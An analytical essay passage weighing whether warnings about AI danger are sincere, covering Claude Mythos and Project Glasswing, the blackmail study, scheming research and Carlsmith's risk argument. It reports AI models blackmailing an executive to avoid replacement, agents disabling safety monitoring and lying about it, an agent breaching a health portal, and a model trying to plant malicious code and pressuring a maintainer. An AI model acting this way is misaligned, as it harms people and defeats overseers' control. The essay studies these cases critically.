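3. The people who give the warning also publish results that count against it. Honest investigators will get some of these, and someone running a scare has little reason to release them.
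4. The warning costs them something. Talk is cheap for a liar, but lost income isn't.
5. Harm appears outside staged tests. A researcher who writes a scenario can write it to come out frightening, but nobody writes an accident.

Publishing awkward results and making a personal sacrifice are mainly signs of sincerity, and someone who is sincerely mistaken can pass both tests. Paul Ehrlich bet his own money on scarcity and was wrong. Reproduction, a checkable mechanism and unplanned harm are better evidence about the danger itself. A true warning can also fail a test. The physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere couldn't publish their calculations in wartime, and nobody can wait for an extinction to happen to confirm a warning about it.

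Two pieces of evidence can differ greatly in strength, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a company withholds its own product as too dangerous to sell, and the chance of its doing this is 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.5 if the company is manufacturing it for publicity. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, which raises the probability of a real danger from 50% to only 55%. Then suppose an outside body reproduces the dangerous capability, which has a chance of 0.7 if the danger is real and 0.1 if it isn't. That ratio is 7, which alone would raise the probability from 50% to 88%. Together, the two pieces of evidence give odds of 8.4 to 1, or about 89%.

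Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the danger is real. They often aren't, because a company that withholds a model also decides who may test it. If it chose friendly testers, the chance that they would confirm a manufactured danger might be 0.35 instead of 0.1. The second ratio would then fall to 2, and the combined probability would fall to 71%.

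### The model that Anthropic held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write passable paragraphs, and held back the full version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. Critics accused the company of seeking publicity. Six months later two researchers at Brown University built their own copy, and in November OpenAI released the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 could write as well as OpenAI claimed, but the harm didn't follow. Reproducing a capability shows that it exists, but not how much damage people will do with it.

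When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, sceptics could point to GPT-2 as a precedent, because Anthropic's Dario Amodei had worked on it. The company said the new model was a leap forward in finding and attacking weaknesses in software, and restricted it to selected organisations, which could use it to repair their own systems first. The programme, called Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million of free use.

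The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the launch "a fantastic PR move" and complained that journalists had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically while the company refused to release details. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes an expert who thought the announcement "smells overhyped" because outsiders couldn't evaluate the model. Even Wiblin, a podcaster whom critics had accused of alarmism, had doubts, and put himself at "50/50" in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*.

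One outside body, the British government's AI Security Institute, did get to evaluate the model. It reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model solved 73% of expert-level security exercises, which no model could do before April 2025. The institute also had it try to take over a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. But the network had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

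Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) is the fullest review of the public evidence. It separates claims about discovery (finding a weakness) from claims about exploitation (turning a known weakness into a working attack), which the publicity had merged. An attacker needs both. On exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of tests and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics saw no difference between the two models because they looked at results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos, or at tests where both models scored close to the maximum.

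The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. That could reflect a better model or just much more spending on the search. A start-up called AISLE reported that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. The hardest case was curl, a widely used data-transfer program that other AI tools had already searched, in which Mythos Preview found one minor flaw. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model's advantage was probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter.

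By November there were seven months of results. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read.

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
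| Patched | 629 |

In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed and asked whether the project had been an overhyped marketing campaign. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of the two sets of figures, explains that 629 flaws have a published repair and that the ledger gives 217 of those the status "fixed". Both totals come from Anthropic, and neither includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft repaired quietly in their own products. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may explain the tone but doesn't make its arithmetic wrong.

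A low number of repairs is weak evidence that the danger was invented. It mostly reflects how much time maintainers have, and a real flaw is more dangerous if it goes unrepaired. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) attributes the low number to a shortage of people to check the findings. The low number does count against the promise that Glasswing would make the world's software safe before attackers caught up.

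Garrity also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws he could trace to Anthropic. This looks more damaging than his other figure, but it fits two explanations. Anthropic tells maintainers about a flaw privately before it publishes the details, so we would expect few attacks if the programme worked, and also if the flaws were never worth attacking. The figure would be stronger evidence if criminals had had a model like Mythos for a year and done nothing with it.

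The evidence of exaggeration is better. Anthropic gives a "true positive" rate of 94.2%, but that rate covers only the 17% of findings that outside firms reviewed, and it counts duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. The results could be a lot worse when maintainers did the checking. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports. Of the 34 published by early November, according to VulnCheck, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine were still awaiting assessment. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Anthropic's April claim of thousands of high- and critical-severity flaws was probably too high if it relied on Claude's own ratings.

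Anthropic has a fairly good record of publishing results that are awkward for it, though Schneier made a fair criticism in June. *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company posts a digital fingerprint of each finding while the details are still secret. Once the details are published, anyone can check them against the fingerprint. A match doesn't prove that a flaw is serious, but the check prevents the company from rewriting its claims unnoticed. In November Anthropic also lowered three of its own totals after finding that many reports duplicated others. A company inflating a scare would be unlikely to volunteer that correction, but Garrity was already counting, so the duplicates might have come to light anyway.

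Anthropic lost some sales by withholding the model, but only for about two months. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Withholding the earlier model also brought the company enormous publicity, so a ratio near 1.2 seems right for that decision.

Outsiders confirmed that Mythos could carry out attacks, so it was not a second GPT-2, but the evidence did not fully support the claims about discovery. Schneier may also be right that the launch was a public relations success. But the confirmed danger is to computer systems, and these figures are not evidence about human extinction.

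### Staged experiments

Much of the evidence that AI systems might turn against people comes from scenarios that researchers wrote. The best known is *Agentic Misalignment*, a study that Anthropic published in June 2025. Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models from several companies the job of handling email at a fictional firm. In the main scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was going to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so in 79%.

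The obvious objection is that the researchers set up the blackmail. They put the threat and the means of blackmail side by side in a small pile of emails, and ruled out less harmful options. On this view, the model was following a familiar plot, because language models learn from many stories, and an affair mentioned early in a story tends to be revealed later. Lynch and his colleagues acknowledged much of this, and wrote that they knew of no case of such behaviour in real use.

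The researchers ran a control in which the model faced no replacement and its goal didn't conflict with the firm's. Blackmail almost disappeared, so the compromising email alone didn't produce it. They also released their code so that others could repeat the tests. In another experiment, they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. That is the opposite of what we would expect if the model were acting out a thriller, although whatever made it suspicious may also have changed its behaviour in other ways.

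A staged test can still produce real evidence, as when car makers crash cars on purpose. A crash test shows that a car can fail in a certain way, and the blackmail study shows that ordinary safety training didn't prevent this kind of conduct. But engineers also know how often cars hit walls, while nobody knows how often an AI agent will encounter an executive with a secret and a deadline. We therefore can't use the 96% figure to estimate how common blackmail would be in offices.

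A month later, *Lessons from a Chimp*, by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, criticised the whole field of research on AI "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of goals that developers didn't intend. It compared this research with the attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan, and people took it for a new compound word, but she might just have been naming the water and then the bird. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed video of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that Nim was mostly copying his trainers. The ape researchers wanted to believe that apes could talk, and they relied on striking anecdotes. *Lessons from a Chimp* argues that research on scheming has similar faults. It relies too much on anecdotes, has too little theory about what scheming is, and too often describes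 models as if they had human motives.

Their criticism fits some studies better than others. The blackmail study counted outcomes over many runs and had a control, so it was more than an anecdote. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, measured covert rule-breaking across more than 180 test environments. Extra training cut it from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 model, but it also made the model more likely to notice that it was being tested, which could explain part of the improvement. The complaint about theory still stands, because researchers have no reliable way to tell whether a model behaves well in general or only when it suspects a test.

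The work on scheming shares a weakness with the ape research, because many of the people who look for scheming already expect to find it. But if they were manufacturing the danger, it would be odd for them to include the control condition, publish the code and report the successful remedy.

### Misbehaviour that nobody scripted

In 2026 AI agents began to cause trouble outside experiments. According to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026), OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, most of them from May or June. Four days later it described two more recent ones. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" persistence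 with a task, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable".

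That delay seems to count against the charge of manufactured alarm. A company that wanted to advertise its product's frightening power would presumably have publicized the story in June, especially with a foreign government as the victim. Three months of silence looks much more like embarrassment. The later disclosures also exposed OpenAI to angry governments and gave its critics material, so they went against the company's interests more clearly than Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos did.

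The third case falls between an experiment and an accident. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the safeguards against hacking off. The model went beyond the test, tried to get malicious code into a real software project, and deceived and pressured its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic investigated separately and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

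*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the institute then replayed the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't reduce the rate of attacks. When the researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. This counts against the idea that models misbehave only because they take the situation for fiction. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. The finding is harder to dismiss because it came from the institute where Summerfield and his colleagues wrote their critique a year earlier, and because the institute was reporting a failure in its own test.

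These cases have limits too. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many tasks its agents carried out without trouble, so the count of nineteen can't be turned into a rate. Most of the published accounts come from the companies, and outsiders can't rerun an accident to check them. In the July test, people had deliberately removed the protections that ordinary customers' models have. An agent that gets past a barrier to finish its assignment isn't obviously seeking power for itself, and a badly written program can also do damage that its owner never ordered.

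Still, critics can no longer support the charge by saying that the danger rests only on scenarios, because some harm has occurred, even if it was small. That harm may be only weak evidence of extinction risk. Suppose that incidents like these had a 95% chance of happening by now if AI is on course to escape human control permanently, and a 70% chance if it isn't, since unreliable agents would cause some trouble either way. The incidents would then be about 1.4 times as likely in the first case, which would raise a 10% estimate to 13%.

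### From misbehaviour to extinction

The remaining steps to extinction are inferred. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith laid out the argument as a series of claims about the years up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Claim | Carlsmith's 2021 estimate |
|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI agents at a reasonable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
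| Agents with the right aims are much harder to build than badly aimed ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some badly aimed agents seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity as a whole has lost power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of Carlsmith's probabilities is about 5%, and he later raised his overall estimate above 10%. The incidents of 2026 bear mainly on two of the claims, that good aims are hard to build and that agents seek power. Even if the incidents made both claims certain, which they don't, the product would rise only to about 20%. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about whether misbehaving agents could overpower everyone, and a breached portal is little evidence either way.

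In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the claim about power. People usually defend that claim with instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps an agent get whatever it wants, so agents with very different goals will all seek it. Thorstad thinks this runs together three claims: that power is useful for many goals, that many agents will therefore pursue some of it, and that many will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. The first two may be true, but the argument for catastrophe needs the third. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law.

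One argument for the stronger claim is that developers can't write down exactly what they want. Stuart Russell imagined a machine that, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put this to GPT-4o, an already old OpenAI model, and it refused on sensible moral grounds. He thinks language models understand instructions far too well to make such mistakes. He is also unworried by a simple program that learned to collect keys when its trainers wanted it to open chests, because no known example of this kind comes close to the error a catastrophe would require.

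The formal argument comes from a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simplified version, an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If we assign four different values to the four outcomes, shutdown is the best choice in only a quarter of the possible arrangements. In that sense, staying on and keeping options open is best for "most" goals. Thorstad replies by adding a place called Dreamland, which the agent can never leave and where it can do any of many harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland contains 96 outcomes and the rest of the world 4, then by the same count, going to Dreamland is best in 96% of arrangements. Either agents really would go there, in which case engineers have an easy fix, or counting arrangements doesn't tell us what agents will do.

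He clearly prefers the second answer. When a decent person is choosing whether to help an old lady across the road or rob her, adding more possible crimes doesn't make them more likely to commit one. The values people get from their upbringing, or an AI gets from its training, aren't random.

This is a strong objection to the theorem as evidence about real systems. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar had tried to close the gap in 2023 with a result about trained agents that face a new situation, but they still had to assume that an agent's goal is roughly a random pick from the goals that fit its training. The dispute is about whether training narrows the choice to decent goals.

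Thorstad's evidence from conversation is much weaker. GPT-4o's refusal shows that the model can recognise a monstrous plan, but recognising that an act is wrong doesn't guarantee avoiding it, in models or in people. In the July test, a far more capable model often gave the right answer about attacks and attacked anyway. In the blackmail study, the models sometimes noted in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical before going ahead.

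Thorstad also asks for more than Carlsmith's argument needs. He wants proof that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably seek catastrophic power, whereas Carlsmith claims only that *some* badly aimed systems would seek power over people. If companies run millions of agents, even a rare failure could cause trouble. But this defense of Carlsmith also weakens the case that humanity would lose control, because if most agents are trustworthy, people can use them to stop the few that aren't. Without claiming to have shown that AI is safe, Thorstad argues that governments have given the danger more attention than the published arguments can support. That is a fair objection to a proposed ban but a much weaker one to more testing.

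Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed the academic literature on AI and existential risk. In September 2024 they searched two databases of academic journals, found 233 results, and kept 81 after removing duplicates and irrelevant papers. At least two of the three read each paper. They found many bold claims with little support. Some authors made the danger depend on machines becoming conscious, without explaining how that would happen. Many calculated probabilities and thresholds, which the reviewers think make speculation look precise. One paper, for example, put the risk at about 0.05% if developers rely on agents built from language models. Almost none discussed the chips, money, energy and institutions that a runaway AI would need. The reviewers conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries", a term for problems it would be nice to have, than to plausible dangers that policymakers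 should prioritize.

The fault concerning consciousness is the easiest to set aside, because Carlsmith's chain doesn't mention consciousness and an agent needn't feel anything to break into a government database. The review's choice of papers is a bigger problem. Bareis and colleagues note that books, blogs and other work without peer review dominate this debate, but their search left all of it out. Carlsmith's 2021 report wasn't a journal article either. The search also came before the blackmail study and the incidents of 2026. The papers could be just as badly argued if the danger were real, so their weakness doesn't show that it was manufactured.

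The review itself implausibly claims that the ties between Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and JD Vance helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy. Andreessen argued against the safety movement in his essay, and Vance did the same in his speech in Paris.

Sceptics' evidence needs the same checking as everyone else's. Yearly gains on MMLU, a test of exam questions, had to shrink as models approached the maximum score of 100%. *Humanity in the Age of AI* takes the fall in those gains, from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose, as a sign of diminishing returns. Its table of risks also records misaligned superintelligence as "None observed", but nobody has built a superintelligence, so none could have been observed.

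The complaint about missing chips and power stations is harder for AI safety advocates to answer. This gap is also why an automated economy is such a useful checkpoint. An advocate who thinks AI could kill everyone before the economy can run without people should explain what would keep the machines running afterwards, or why the system would kill everyone even if the machines then stopped. Either answer would specify part of the mechanism, which engineers could start checking.
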